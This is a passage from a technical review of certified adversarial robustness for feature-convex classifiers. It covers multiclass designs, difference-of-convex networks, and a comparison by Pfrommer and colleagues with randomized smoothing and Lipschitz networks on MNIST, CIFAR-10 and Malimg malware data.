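Γ > ‖w‖₁ · L · λᴰ · ε,

where w is the head's weight vector for the correct class. Solving for ε gives the feature-convex formula for a linear g, whose gradient is w everywhere. A convex head would therefore need no new theory, only its own gradient in place of w. A fair experiment would train both kinds of head on the same extractor and compare their certified accuracy on the sensitive class.

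### Invertible maps

Nesterov and colleagues put an invertible network before a strictly convex one. They were predicting numbers, such as the properties of molecules, and wanted the inputs with any given prediction to form one connected set that they could move along. In one test, the model learned a function with a banana-shaped valley, which the invertible network straightened so that a convex function could describe it.

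Used as a classifier, this model could give class 2 any region made by smoothly bending and stretching a convex one. It could not split class 2 into separate pieces or give it a hole. When Nesterov and colleagues tried a function with two separate minima, the model could not fit it. An invertible map would also fail in the one-dimensional example, because a continuous invertible function of one variable always rises or always falls, so class 2 would still be a single interval.

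The map (x, |x|) succeeds there because it has more outputs than inputs. In feature space, the segment from (−2, 2) to (2, 2) passes through (0, 2), which no input maps to. Class 2 can therefore be connected in feature space even when it is split in two in input space.

After an invertible map, a convex head has a clear advantage over a linear one because it can confine class 2 to a bounded region. In one dimension, that region can be an interval, whereas a linear head gives class 2 everything on one side of a threshold. In higher dimensions, if the map and its inverse are continuous on the whole space, a linear head always leaves class 2 unbounded, so class 1 can't surround it.

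A useful Lipschitz constant is harder to get. The function x + x³ is invertible, yet it gets steeper without limit. Nesterov and colleagues did not need such a limit. One way to impose it is with layers of the form x + F(x), where F has a Lipschitz constant c below 1. Each layer is then invertible and has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 + c. But the bounds multiply across layers, so ten layers with c = 0.5 have a combined bound of about 58, and the formula divides the certified radius by that number.

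Training may also be difficult. When Nesterov and colleagues trained both networks together, they often got stuck in poor solutions or ended up with overly complicated maps that extrapolated badly. They got better results by training the model as a variational autoencoder, which adds random noise to the features. For images, they used a map that was only approximately invertible and reduced 1,296 pixels to 40 features. A certified classifier could use such a map, because the certificate requires a Lipschitz constant but not invertibility.

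### Frozen pretrained encoders

A pretrained encoder can supply far more informative features than raw pixels, but it rarely has a usable Lipschitz constant. Many encoders are transformers, whose attention layers combine parts of the input using weights that depend on the input. Brau and colleagues explain that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs. Modified versions have one, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

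Ordinary convolutional encoders have finite Lipschitz constants, but these can be very large. Brau and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image for which the gap between the top two scores of a standard ResNet-56 falls from 10.2 to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. The average slope is about 146, so the gap's Lipschitz constant must be at least that large. Even computing the constant exactly would therefore give small certified radii.

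Randomized smoothing avoids the problem because it needs no constant for the encoder. In *Certifying Adapters*, Deng, Hong and colleagues (2024) froze a pretrained network, trained a smaller network (the adapter) to correct its features for noise, and added a linear head. On CIFAR-10, this raised certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1 from 37.6% to 65.1%. The frozen network had already been trained for robustness, and the adapter had 18 layers, so frozen features may not account for much of the gain. Each certificate depended only on the labels given to 100,000 noisy copies of an image, so a convex head would help only by labelling noisy images more accurately.

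In *Feature-Space Smoothing*, Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026) smooth the features instead of the labels. They scale the encoder's output to length 1 and average it over many noisy copies of the image. They prove a lower bound on the cosine similarity between the averaged features of an altered image and the original image's features. If noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 leaves an average similarity of 0.9, no change with an ℓ2 norm of up to 0.24 can bring the smoothed similarity below 0.5. The method works with CLIP and other widely used image encoders without changing their weights.

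Averaging also gives the smoothed encoder a known Lipschitz constant, so a convex head could certify its predictions. The unsmoothed encoder outputs unit-length vectors, so the component of its output in any direction lies between −1 and 1. Averaging that component over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ limits its slope to √(2/π)/σ, or about 0.8/σ. This holds in every direction, so the smoothed encoder's ℓ2 Lipschitz constant is at most about 0.8/σ, or 3.2 for σ = 0.25. Two averages of unit-length vectors are at most 2 apart, so the certified radius for this σ could never exceed about 0.63.

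Such a classifier would lose the speed and certainty that make convex certificates attractive, because it would depend on random sampling.

The convex head might also be only slightly more accurate than a linear one. CLIP matches images to text with a dot product, which is a linear score, so a linear head may already separate many classes well. A convex head is more likely to help when the sensitive class contains several very different kinds of input, because a convex ReLU network computes the largest of several linear scores and can use a different score to recognise each kind.

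## Handling more than two classes

A convex classifier separates one sensitive class from everything else, but many problems have more than two labels. A security team, for instance, may want to know whether a file is malware and, if so, which family it belongs to.

The obvious design, used by Sivaprasad and colleagues, gives each class its own convex score and predicts the class with the highest score. The tangent-plane certificate does not work for this design, because the difference between two convex scores is not always convex.

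### Why the largest of several convex scores gives no simple certificate

Suppose the input is a single number x, the score for class 1 is |x|, and the score for class 2 is max(1, 3x − 5). Both functions are convex. Ties go to class 2.

| x | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 score | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Class 2 score | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Difference | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

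The difference is 0 at x = 1 and −1 at x = 3, but 1 at their midpoint, x = 2, so it is not convex. It isn't concave either, because it is 0 at x = −1 and x = 1, but −1 at x = 0. Class 1 contains every x below −1 and every x between 1 and 2.5. Class 2 contains the rest, so each class consists of two separate intervals.

At x = 1.9 the difference is 0.9 and its slope is 1, so the usual formula would give a radius of 0.9. But x = 2.6, which is 0.7 away, has scores of 2.6 and 2.8 and belongs to class 2.

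Certifying class 1 requires a lower bound on its score and an upper bound on the rival class's score. Tangents can't give the upper bound, for the same reason they can't certify class 2 in a binary classifier.

Sivaprasad and colleagues wanted the extra flexibility of multiple outputs. On a two-dimensional dataset with two classes, their convex network with one output could learn only the boundary of a convex region, while a version with two outputs learned a nonconvex boundary. Because of this flexibility, their image accuracies do not carry over to a certifiable classifier with one score.

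They also combined several single-output convex networks, using a separate gating network to choose one for each input. Each convex network has a certificate for one of its classes, but a small change to the input could make the gating network choose a different convex network, so the combination would need a certificate for the gating network too.

### A convex detector followed by any classifier

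Pfrommer and colleagues describe two multiclass designs that keep the certificate for one sensitive class. In the simpler design, a cascade, a feature-convex classifier first decides whether the input belongs to the sensitive class. If it doesn't, a second classifier of any type chooses among the remaining labels. The second classifier can't change the first classifier's decision, so the first classifier's certificate holds for the whole system.

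The sensitive class can also be a group of labels, with the later classifier choosing within the group. Pfrommer and colleagues tried this on Malimg, with 24 classes of malware and one "clean" class. Malimg has no harmless programs, so they used mock clean files. A feature-convex detector decided whether each file was malware, and if it was, a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer convolutional network, predicted the family. The overall accuracy was 96.5%, although the system distinguished a few of the families poorly.

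The certificate covers only the detector's decision. If the detector flags a malicious file, no change smaller than the certified radius can make the system classify it as clean. Such a change might still make the ResNet-18 predict a different malware family, because that prediction isn't certified. This matters if, for example, a company isolates a computer infected with ransomware but only deletes adware. Clean files have no certificate because they are the non-sensitive class.

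The 96.5% figure counts a malicious file as an error when the system recognises it as malware but picks the wrong family, so it is not a detection rate. It is also weak evidence about false alarms on real harmless software, since the clean files were only stand-ins.

Certified radii varied between malware families, and families with large radii in one norm tended to have large radii in the others. Pfrommer and colleagues suggest that families with larger radii lie further from the clean files. That is plausible, but a family with small radii could also be far from the clean files if the classifier's score curves sharply around that family.

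A designer who needs to certify the family as well could replace the ResNet-18 with a Lipschitz-constrained network. The full label would then be certified within the smaller of the two radii.

### One convex score against several concave ones

The other design of Pfrommer and colleagues gives the sensitive class a convex score g₁ and every other class i a concave score gᵢ. Negating the output of an ICNN makes it concave. Subtracting a concave function is the same as adding a convex one, so every difference g₁ − gᵢ is convex, and the usual formula gives a radius within which class 1 stays ahead of class i. The smallest of these is a certified radius for class 1:

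r(x) = the minimum over i of (g₁ − gᵢ) / (Lip(φ) · ‖∇g₁ − ∇gᵢ‖*),

with all scores and gradients evaluated at φ(x).

Take three classes, two inputs and no feature map:

- g₁(x) = |x₁| + |x₂|
- g₂(x) = 3 − |x₂|
- g₃(x) = 4 − 3|x₁ − 2|

At (3, 1) the scores are 4, 2 and 1, so the classifier predicts class 1. The gradients are (1, 1), (0, −1) and (−3, 0).

| Rival | Lead of class 1 | Gradient of the difference | ℓ1 radius | ℓ2 radius | ℓ∞ radius |
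|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 2 | 2 | (1, 2) | 1 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Class 3 | 3 | (4, 1) | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.6 |

The certified radii are therefore 0.75, 0.73 and 0.6. Class 3 determines all of them even though it has the lowest score, because class 1's lead over it shrinks faster. Checking only the class with the second-highest score would give an ℓ1 radius of 1, which is wrong because lowering x₁ by 0.8 moves the input into class 3, with scores of 3.2 for class 1 and 3.4 for class 3.

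This design can also produce regions that a cascade can't. In the example, (0, 1) is in class 2 and (2, 1.5) is in class 3, but their midpoint, (1, 1.25), is in class 1. A cascade with an input-convex detector would have to put all the non-sensitive classes in one convex region, which would include the midpoint. In this design, each rival has its own convex region where it scores at least as high as class 1, and class 1 covers everything outside those regions.

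Keeping the rivals separate can also lead to larger certificates, at least with randomized smoothing. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reports an average certified radius of 0.50 with all the rivals merged into one class and 0.61 with them kept separate. Pfrommer and colleagues built only the cascade, so it is unclear whether their other design has a similar advantage or how accurate it would be.

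The same idea is useful with only two labels. If class 1 requires several convex scores to all be positive, class 2 is a union of convex regions. Anderson, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2023) studied such classifiers in *Tight Certified Robustness via Min-Max Representations of ReLU Neural Networks*. These classifiers have the minimum-of-maxima form from Anderson's thesis, so convex optimisation can certify them exactly.

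One classifier used 15 convex scores, each the maximum of 15 linear functions, to distinguish handwritten 3s from 8s. It was compared with an ordinary ReLU network of similar clean accuracy, verified with α,β-CROWN. The convex-score classifier had larger certified ℓ∞ radii, and checking one image at one radius took 0.48 seconds, compared with 3.67 seconds for the ReLU network. The two networks also differed in architecture and training, so the verification method may not explain all of the gain in radius.

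Anderson and colleagues left networks with several outputs to future work. But finding the exact radius for the convex-against-concave design only requires solving one convex program per competing class, because each difference g₁ − gᵢ is convex.

### Certifying every class

A one-versus-rest scheme tries to give every class a certificate by training a separate convex detector for each, with that class as the sensitive one. If a detector's score is positive, the usual formula gives a radius within which the score stays positive.

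A certificate for one detector does not guarantee that the final prediction stays the same. Suppose only the detector for class 3 fires, with a certified radius of 0.5. A change of size 0.2 might make the detector for class 5 fire too, and the tangent argument can't rule this out. The system then needs a rule for choosing between the two classes, and picking the higher score brings back the difference of convex functions.

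Two input-convex detectors must both fire on some inputs unless each has a single flat boundary and the two boundaries are parallel. The region where a detector does not fire is convex. If this region is not one side of a flat boundary, the space outside it contains two half-spaces that face in different directions. Every point in the space lies on a segment joining these half-spaces. If the other detector fired in neither half-space, then by convexity it would never fire, so it must fire somewhere that the first detector also fires. This overlap may contain no realistic inputs, but an attacker can search for it.

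The certificates are still useful if the system handles overlaps in one of these ways:

- **Report every class whose detector fires.** A change within the certified radius can't remove a class from the list, although it may add others.
- **Rank the classes in advance and choose the highest-ranked one whose detector fires.** The top class then has a full certificate. For any other class, a change within the radius can only replace the label with a higher-ranked one. If the ranking follows severity, an attacker can't make a certified threat look less severe.

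If no detector fires, the system can assign a default label or ask a person to decide. Such an input has no certificate. However, an attacker can't make a detected input undetected with a change smaller than its certified radius. Raising the detectors' thresholds τ leaves fewer inputs with no label but more with several.

### Networks built as differences of convex functions

Some networks use a difference of convex functions on purpose. *CDiNN* (Sankaranarayanan and Rengaswamy, 2021) proposed two versions. The first subtracts one ICNN's output from another's, and the second is a single ICNN that allows negative weights in its output layer. Every twice-differentiable function is a difference of two convex functions, so these networks regain most of the flexibility that an ICNN lacks. When trained to fit sin(5x)/5 between −1 and 1, an ICNN had a mean squared error of 0.008, and a CDiNN had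 0.0002.

This approach loses the closed-form radius. Sankaranarayanan and Rengaswamy wanted to find inputs that minimise a network's output, not to certify robustness. Their method replaces the subtracted function with its tangent, solves the resulting convex problem and repeats from the solution. Each round gives an output no higher than the last, but the search can end at a local minimum. Awasthi and Mao (2023), in *DC-Programming for Neural Network Optimizations*, used a closely related algorithm to search for adversarial attacks. Like any attack, it can prove that a classifier is vulnerable but not that it is safe.

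Writing a network as a difference of convex functions cannot by itself make certification easy, because every ReLU network has this form. With one hidden layer, the units with positive output weights add up to one convex function, and those with negative weights add up to the function that the network subtracts. For deeper networks, the key is the identity

ReLU(p − q) = max(p, q) − q.

If p and q are convex, their maximum is also convex, and the result is again a difference of convex functions. In *DCEmbed*, Sreekumar, Vitercik and colleagues (2026) apply this decomposition, which they credit to Awasthi and colleagues, layer by layer to optimise systems that contain trained networks. Their method is also a local search and gives no certificates.

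Exact certification is hard even with one hidden layer and no biases. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) explains that deciding whether such a network's score is ever positive is equivalent to deciding whether one zonotope, a polytope formed by adding line segments, is not contained in another. The containment problem is coNP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. The network's score is zero at the origin and proportional to distance along any ray from it. If the score is positive anywhere, it is positive arbitrarily close to the origin, so even deciding whether the origin has any safe radius is hard.

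Splitting a trained network can also cause numerical problems. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), which uses a similar split to explain image classifiers, had to correct for weights that grow very large during the split. Two very large functions that nearly cancel are a poor basis for bounds, because a small relative error in either can exceed their difference.

Researchers in robust control do use the split to prove bounds. They linearise one of the two convex functions and bound the resulting error. Because the error is convex, its maximum over a polytope is at a corner. *Handling nonlinearities and uncertainties of fed-batch cultivations with difference of convex functions* (2023) applies this to a neural network model of a bioprocess and finds the controller less conservative than standard linearisation-based designs. *Deep Learning Model Predictive Control for Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's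 Disease* (2025) takes the same approach to predicting how a patient's brain will respond to stimulation. *Configuration-Constrained Tube MPC for Difference-of-Convex Nonlinear Systems* (Badalamenti, Borja-Conde and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to systems with uncertain parameters.

A similar calculation gives ℓ1 certificates to classifiers with one convex score per class. It replaces the predicted class's score with its tangent at the input, then subtracts the highest rival score. The result is concave and never exceeds the predicted class's true lead, so if it is positive at every corner of an ℓ1 ball around the input, the prediction does not change anywhere in the ball. In the example at x = 1.9, the tangent to |x| is x itself. Moving left by r leaves a lead of 0.9 − r, and moving right by r > 0.1 leaves a lead of 1.2 − 2r. Both are positive for any r below 0.6, which is the true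 distance to class 2.

This test works for whichever class the network predicts, as long as every score is exactly convex. It takes as many forward passes as the earlier ℓ1 test for class 2, because each pass gives the scores of all the classes. Like that test, it is much slower than the closed formula and impractical for the ℓ∞ norm.

No verifier for image classifiers appears to use the split in the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm. A general verifier such as α,β-CROWN can still certify a difference of ICNNs as it would any other ReLU network. For ℓ2 changes, *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) offers a bound designed to be tighter than ordinary bound propagation and still usable on large networks.

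## Testing the classifier and comparing it with other certified methods

A test of a one-sided classifier measures clean accuracy on each class and certified accuracy on the sensitive class at a range of radii. These accuracies all depend on the threshold τ, so results for two methods are comparable only if both use the same rule to choose τ.

### The balanced-accuracy procedure

Pfrommer and colleagues use the τ that balances the two clean accuracies. The whole test has four steps:

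1. Compute the score of every test input and, for class 1 inputs, the dual norm of the gradient.
2. Find the τ at which the two clean accuracies are closest.
3. Compute the certified radius of each class 1 input with that τ. Misclassified inputs get no radius.
4. For each radius r, plot the share of class 1 inputs whose certified radius is at least r.

The curve starts at the clean accuracy on class 1 and never rises. It crosses 50% at the median certified radius, which is a convenient single number for comparing many classifiers.

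Without a rule for choosing τ, testers could make the radii almost as large as they liked. Raising τ by t adds t/(Lip(φ) · ‖∇g‖*) to every certified radius. If the steepest slope of an input-convex score is 0.01, raising τ by 1 adds 100 to the ℓ1 radius.

The ten examples used earlier to set τ show the effect. Suppose there is no feature map, and the class 1 examples, with scores of 3.1, 1.4, 0.6, −0.2 and −0.9, have gradients with dual norms of 0.5, 0.4, 0.25, 0.4 and 0.5, respectively.

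| τ | Clean accuracy, class 1 | Clean accuracy, class 2 | Certified accuracy at radius 3 | Certified accuracy at radius 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 80% | 40% | 20% |
| 0.4 | 80% | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| 1.2 | 100% | 40% | 60% | 60% |

All three rows describe the same network. Raising τ from 0.4 to 1.2 triples certified accuracy at radius 5, but the classifier then mislabels most of class 2, which a plot of class 1 alone would not show.

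Equal accuracy on both classes is a research convention that few real detectors would use. A malware detector with 98% accuracy on each class flags 20 of every 1,000 harmless files, which may be far too many. Someone choosing a detector should decide what false alarm rate they can tolerate, set each method's τ to give that rate, and then compare the resulting curves.

### The full surface

For a convex classifier, the full surface of certified accuracy over τ and radius costs almost nothing beyond the first step of the procedure. If g is the score before adding τ, a class 1 input has a certified radius of at least r, for any r above zero, exactly when

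τ ≥ r · Lip(φ) · ‖∇g(φ(x))‖* − g(φ(x)).

The score and the dual norm, stored for each input, are therefore enough to compute every point on the surface. Pfrommer and colleagues plot the surface against the difference in clean accuracy rather than τ, which makes it comparable between methods, because a τ of 0.4 is meaningful only within one network.

Randomized smoothing has no such shortcut, because changing the underlying classifier's threshold τ changes how it labels each noisy copy, which affects the vote in a way that is hard to predict. Even finding the balanced τ requires a search that labels the whole test set at each step. Pfrommer and colleagues stop this search when the two accuracies are within one percentage point of each other. Mapping the surface would require certifying every input again for each τ, which would take about 31 hours per τ for 1,000 Malimg files at the speeds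 they measured.

### Four tasks and seven rivals

Pfrommer and colleagues tested their classifiers on the first 1,000 test inputs for each of four tasks. For the digits, shirts and animals, they picked pairs of classes that are hard to tell apart. In the main cat and dog experiment, cats were the sensitive class.

The fourth task was meant to be malware detection, but licences generally prevent researchers from distributing harmless commercial programs. Pfrommer and colleagues instead separated the largest malware family in Malimg, Allaple.A, from an equally large random sample of the other 24 families. The mixed sample was the sensitive class. The rivals were seven existing methods:

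| Rival | How it certifies | Norm it suits best | Network tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing with Gaussian, Laplacian or uniform noise (three methods) | Majority vote over noisy copies | ℓ2 for Gaussian, ℓ1 for the others | 40-layer Wide ResNet for CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 elsewhere |
| Splitting noise | A version of smoothing without randomness | ℓ1 | As above |
| Cayley network | Layers that preserve ℓ2 distances | ℓ2 | Two hidden layers for MNIST, ResNet-9 elsewhere |
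| ℓ∞-distance net | Units that compute ℓ∞ distances | ℓ∞ | Five layers, with 5,120 units in each hidden layer |
| α,β-CROWN | Bound propagation | ℓ∞, because of how the network was trained | One hidden layer of 200 units |

Two of the other methods are missing from some tasks. The Cayley network and the ℓ∞-distance net were too slow for Malimg's 512 × 512 images. The ℓ∞-distance net also stayed near 50% accuracy on cats and dogs throughout training, no better than guessing, although it could learn easier pairs such as planes and cars.

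Most of these methods certify robustness in one norm, so comparing them in another requires converting the certified radius. For example, converting an ℓ2 radius to an ℓ∞ radius means dividing it by 28 for MNIST and by 512 for Malimg. A method can therefore look weak in a norm it wasn't designed for.

### Clean accuracy

These are the balanced clean accuracies that Pfrommer and colleagues report:

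| Method | MNIST 3s and 8s | Malimg | Fashion-MNIST shirts | CIFAR-10 cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex classifier | 99.0% | 97.9% | 83.1% | 68.0% |
| Smoothing, Gaussian | 99.8% | 98.0% | 80.5% | 65.0% |
| Smoothing, Laplacian | 99.8% | 98.0% | 82.1% | 66.6% |
| Smoothing, uniform | 99.6% | 98.4% | 80.7% | 67.2% |
| Splitting noise | 98.4% | 98.6% | 85.8% | 73.0% |
| α,β-CROWN | 99.2% | 97.7% | 83.9% | 61.6% |
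| Cayley network | 100% | – | 87.5% | 76.1% |
| ℓ∞-distance net | 100% | – | 79.4% | – |

The methods differ little on the digits and malware tasks. On the two harder tasks, the convex classifier does better than all three forms of smoothing but worse than splitting noise and the Cayley network. On cats and dogs, it is 8 points behind the Cayley network.

That gap complicates the comparison of radii. Pfrommer and colleagues balance the classes so that readers can compare class 1 curves without considering class 2, but this works only for methods with similar balanced accuracies. At the balanced setting, the convex classifier labels about 68% of dogs correctly and the Cayley network about 76%. Raising the convex classifier to 76% on dogs would require lowering its τ, which would shrink every certified radius for cats.

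### Certified radii by norm

Pfrommer and colleagues publish the radii as curves, without a table of values, so the results are easier to describe in words than in numbers.

In the ℓ1 norm, the convex classifier's certified radii were similar to or larger than those of every other method on all four tasks. Only α,β-CROWN came close. On cats and dogs, the advantage can't hold at very small radii, because certified accuracy at radius zero equals clean accuracy, and two of the other methods have higher clean accuracy.

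The biggest difference was on Malimg, where the convex radii exceeded those of smoothing by two orders of magnitude. This is partly because of how ℓ1 radii grow with the number of inputs, and partly because smoothing limits the radius it can certify, while a convex score has no built-in limit. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, even a unanimous vote of 100,000 noisy copies certifies a radius of only about 3.8σ at the 99.9% confidence level used in these tests. The noise for Malimg had σ = 14, so smoothing could not certify a radius above about 53 for any file.

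A radius of 1,000 on Malimg covers any change to up to 999 bytes, about 0.4% of an image. It also covers smaller changes to more bytes, such as changing 10,000 bytes by up to 25 of 255 steps each, which adds up to at most about 980.

In the ℓ2 norm, the convex classifier's certified radii were moderate and generally slightly smaller than those of Gaussian smoothing. However, smoothing's predictions are random, and Pfrommer and colleagues point out that smoothing will eventually misclassify an altered input within the certified radius if someone keeps resubmitting it.

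In the ℓ∞ norm, the ℓ∞-distance nets had much larger radii on the digits and did clearly better on the shirts, despite a clean accuracy nearly 4 points lower. The convex classifier was comparable to smoothing and α,β-CROWN on all the tasks. The ℓ∞-distance nets are therefore a better choice than the convex classifier for applications that need ℓ∞ certificates on simple images, but they failed on cats and dogs.

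The method can probably do better on digits than the result for 3s and 8s suggests. Pfrommer and colleagues also trained classifiers for all 90 ordered pairs of digits, with 10 passes through the data instead of 60. The pair 3 and 8 was among the hardest, along with 2 and 8, 5 and 8, 4 and 9, and 7 and 9. Pairs that included a 0 or a 1 were usually easy and had larger median radii. For most pairs, the median radius was about the same whichever digit was the sensitive class. The clearest exceptions were 1 with 9 and 4 with 8. By contrast, the choice of sensitive class noticeably affected the results for cats and dogs when there was no feature map.

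### Run time

Pfrommer and colleagues measured the average time to certify one input on a single Nvidia RTX A6000 graphics card. The following times are in seconds:

| Method | MNIST 3s and 8s | Malimg | Fashion-MNIST shirts | CIFAR-10 cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex classifier | 0.0016 | 0.0030 | 0.0018 | 0.0018 |
| Smoothing, Gaussian | 2.16 | 111.9 | 2.41 | 5.78 |
| Splitting noise | 0.60 | 994.5 | 0.19 | 0.77 |
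| α,β-CROWN, one radius only | 6.09 | 6.14 | 6.43 | 9.13 |
| Cayley network | 0.0005 | – | 0.045 | 0.044 |
| ℓ∞-distance net | 0.14 | – | 0.12 | – |

The convex classifier certified images about 3,200 times as fast as Gaussian smoothing on CIFAR-10 and about 38,000 times as fast on Malimg. To certify a million CIFAR-sized images on one card, it would need half an hour, while smoothing would need 67 days. The times in the table understate how long α,β-CROWN would take in use, because each covers a yes-or-no answer at one radius, and finding the largest radius it can prove takes several such runs.

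The number of passes slows smoothing more than the size of its network does. Certifying an image took about 10,000 passes through the Wide ResNet, each taking roughly 0.0006 seconds when run in batches. A single pass took less time than computing a whole convex certificate, even though the Wide ResNet is much larger than the convex classifier.

The Cayley network certified digits three times as fast as the convex classifier, but it was about 25 times slower on the other two tasks it ran on. Speed is therefore a weaker reason to choose a convex classifier over a Lipschitz network than the range of norms the convex classifier covers.

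### How far to trust the comparison

The α,β-CROWN results are weak evidence of what bound propagation can achieve. Pfrommer and colleagues kept α,β-CROWN's running time manageable by using a network with one hidden layer and limiting each run to 30 seconds. That network was the least accurate of all on cats and dogs. They also trained it against ℓ∞ attacks but tested it in all three norms. It still came closest to the convex classifier in the ℓ1 norm, which suggests that a better-trained network and a longer time limit might have changed the ranking.

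The comparison also did not include certified training, which optimizes a network for tight bounds as well as correct answers. Pfrommer and colleagues trained the α,β-CROWN network with adversarial training, which tends to leave a network hard to verify.

For smoothing, Pfrommer and colleagues classified 10,000 noisy copies of each input but calculated the radius as if they had classified 100,000 and got the same proportions of votes. This favors smoothing by giving it larger radii than the actual votes justify, and a real certificate at that level would take about ten times as long to compute. But they also used heavy noise, with a standard deviation of 1.5 on CIFAR-10, where pixel values run only from 0 to 1. Such noise allows large radii but lowers clean accuracy, so smoothing could have been more accurate at small radii with less noise.

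The competing methods also address a harder problem, because nearly all of them can certify both classes. The experiments plot only the class that the convex classifier can certify. This is fair if the application needs certificates for only that class, but the curves partly measure the benefit of specialising, since none of the competing methods was trained to favour one class's certified radii over the other's.

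The Malimg result deserves the most caution. The task separates one malware family from others, so the 97.9% accuracy doesn't measure false alarms on harmless software. The task may also favor an input-convex classifier, because class 2, which must fit into a convex region, was a single family whose files are likely to resemble each other. In a real detector, class 2 would be all harmless software, which is far more varied.

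Finally, the samples were small. About half of the 1,000 test inputs belong to the sensitive class, so a certified accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 4 points. The margin for overall clean accuracy on cats and dogs is about 3 points, so the convex classifier's 0.8-point lead over uniform smoothing on that measure is not good evidence that it is more accurate. Sampling error is very unlikely to explain a gap of two orders of magnitude in radius.

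### Certified classification in 2025 and 2026

Other certified methods have improved considerably since 2023. Smoothing and Lipschitz networks currently give the best results for ℓ2 changes, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026). For ℓ∞ changes, much of the progress on ordinary ReLU networks has come from certified training. All the results in the following table are for multiclass classifiers that certify every class.

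| Method | Data | Norm and radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | ℓ2, 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LipNeXt, trained for larger radii | ImageNet | ℓ2, 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| Gaussian smoothing | ImageNet | ℓ2, 0.14 | – | 56.1% |
| LipNeXt with generated training images | CIFAR-10, 10 classes | ℓ2, 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| AD-CERT | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 79.2% | 65.1% |
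| AD-CERT | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| SortNet | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 54.8% | 40.4% |
| AD-CERT | TinyImageNet, 200 classes | ℓ∞, 1/255 | 40.1% | 28.2% |

Hu and colleagues scaled LipNeXt, a Lipschitz design, to two billion parameters. Its smaller ImageNet radius, 36/255 or about 0.14, is equivalent to changing one colour value in the whole picture by 36 of its 255 steps. The larger radius, 1, allows a single value to go from 0 to 255. At radius 1, LipNeXt's certified accuracy was 8 points higher than the 14.2% of the best earlier Lipschitz model in their comparison. Size still seems to help. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, making the layers four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, though going from 64 to 128 layers brought no gain.

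Smoothing remains well ahead at the small radius. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, report 56.1% for an ImageNet classifier that uses 2,000 noisy copies per image. Hu and colleagues object that smoothing sometimes certifies an input wrongly. The error rate is usually below 0.1%, but they consider even that unacceptable where security depends on the certificate. They add that smoothing takes so much computation that most tests of it have used 1,000 images or fewer.

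Zargarbashi and colleagues try to avoid this computation by training a faster check to replace the vote. The check takes one pass, although choosing the label still takes 50. It approved 56% of the images at radius 0.14, compared with 70% for full smoothing. Its guarantee is also weaker, because it limits wrong approvals to 5% on average over typical inputs and proves nothing about any particular input. That may be enough for a photo service, but it is less reassuring for malware detection, where attackers choose which files to submit and those files need not be typical.

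AD-CERT is a form of certified training described in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026). It first trains a teacher network against attacks, then trains a student network with the same architecture to match the teacher's outputs on attacked images. A second term in the student's loss penalises loose bounds on its outputs. The verifier α,β-CROWN then certifies the seven-layer student.

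Their experiments also show that the way a network is trained greatly affects whether its predictions can be verified. The verifier could not certify any of the first ten images for any of the teachers, even with 1,000 seconds per image. For the students, it certified almost every image that withstood a strong set of attacks. At the larger CIFAR-10 radius, 36.7% of images withstood the attacks and 35.8% were certified.

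But the students had lower clean accuracy than their teachers. At 2/255, the teacher labelled 88.7% of unaltered images correctly and the student 79.2%. At 8/255, the figures were 73.6% and 53.7%, a loss of almost 20 points. Losing clean accuracy in exchange for a proof is therefore not unique to convex classifiers. SortNet, a specialised Lipschitz network, did better than AD-CERT on both measures at 8/255 but considerably worse at 2/255.

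These percentages can't be compared with the 68.0% that the convex classifier reached on cats and dogs. Guessing gives 50% with two classes but 0.1% with a thousand, and the multiclass figures count certificates for every class, while the convex curves count only cats. Even on the same dataset, an overall score doesn't show accuracy on the hardest pairs of classes. LipNeXt classifies 92.7% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Cats and dogs make up a fifth of the test set, so if all the errors were on those two classes, accuracy on them would be only 63.5%. The true figure is surely higher, but it can't be calculated from the overall score.

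No one appears to have tested a certified convex classifier at anything like this scale. The network for cats and dogs has fewer than 40,000 weights, and LipNeXt has about 50,000 times as many. Input size is not the obstacle, since a Malimg image has more values than a standard 224 × 224 colour ImageNet picture. A large, deep convex network has yet to be tested on a task with varied classes.

A direct comparison could use cats and dogs instead of ImageNet. One could train a small LipNeXt, an AD-CERT network and a convex classifier, set τ for each so that all three have the same accuracy on dogs, and plot certified accuracy on cats in all three norms. Lipschitz networks have improved considerably since 2023, but the convex classifier's lead in the ℓ1 norm is the result most likely to hold, because LipNeXt and AD-CERT target other norms.

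## What a convex classifier can fit in principle

On cats and dogs, the convex classifier's clean accuracy was only 68.0%. Either no convex score separates these classes well, or training fails to find one that does. A convex score can provably separate the training images perfectly, but the theoretical guarantees for new images are much weaker.

### Approximating any input-convex classifier

An ICNN with ReLU activations can come as close as desired to any convex function with a finite Lipschitz constant on a closed, bounded region. Chen, Shi and Zhang (2018), in *Optimal Control Via Neural Networks*, proved this in two steps. The maximum of enough linear functions comes close to the convex function, and an ICNN can compute such a maximum exactly, adding one linear function per layer. For three functions, the formula is

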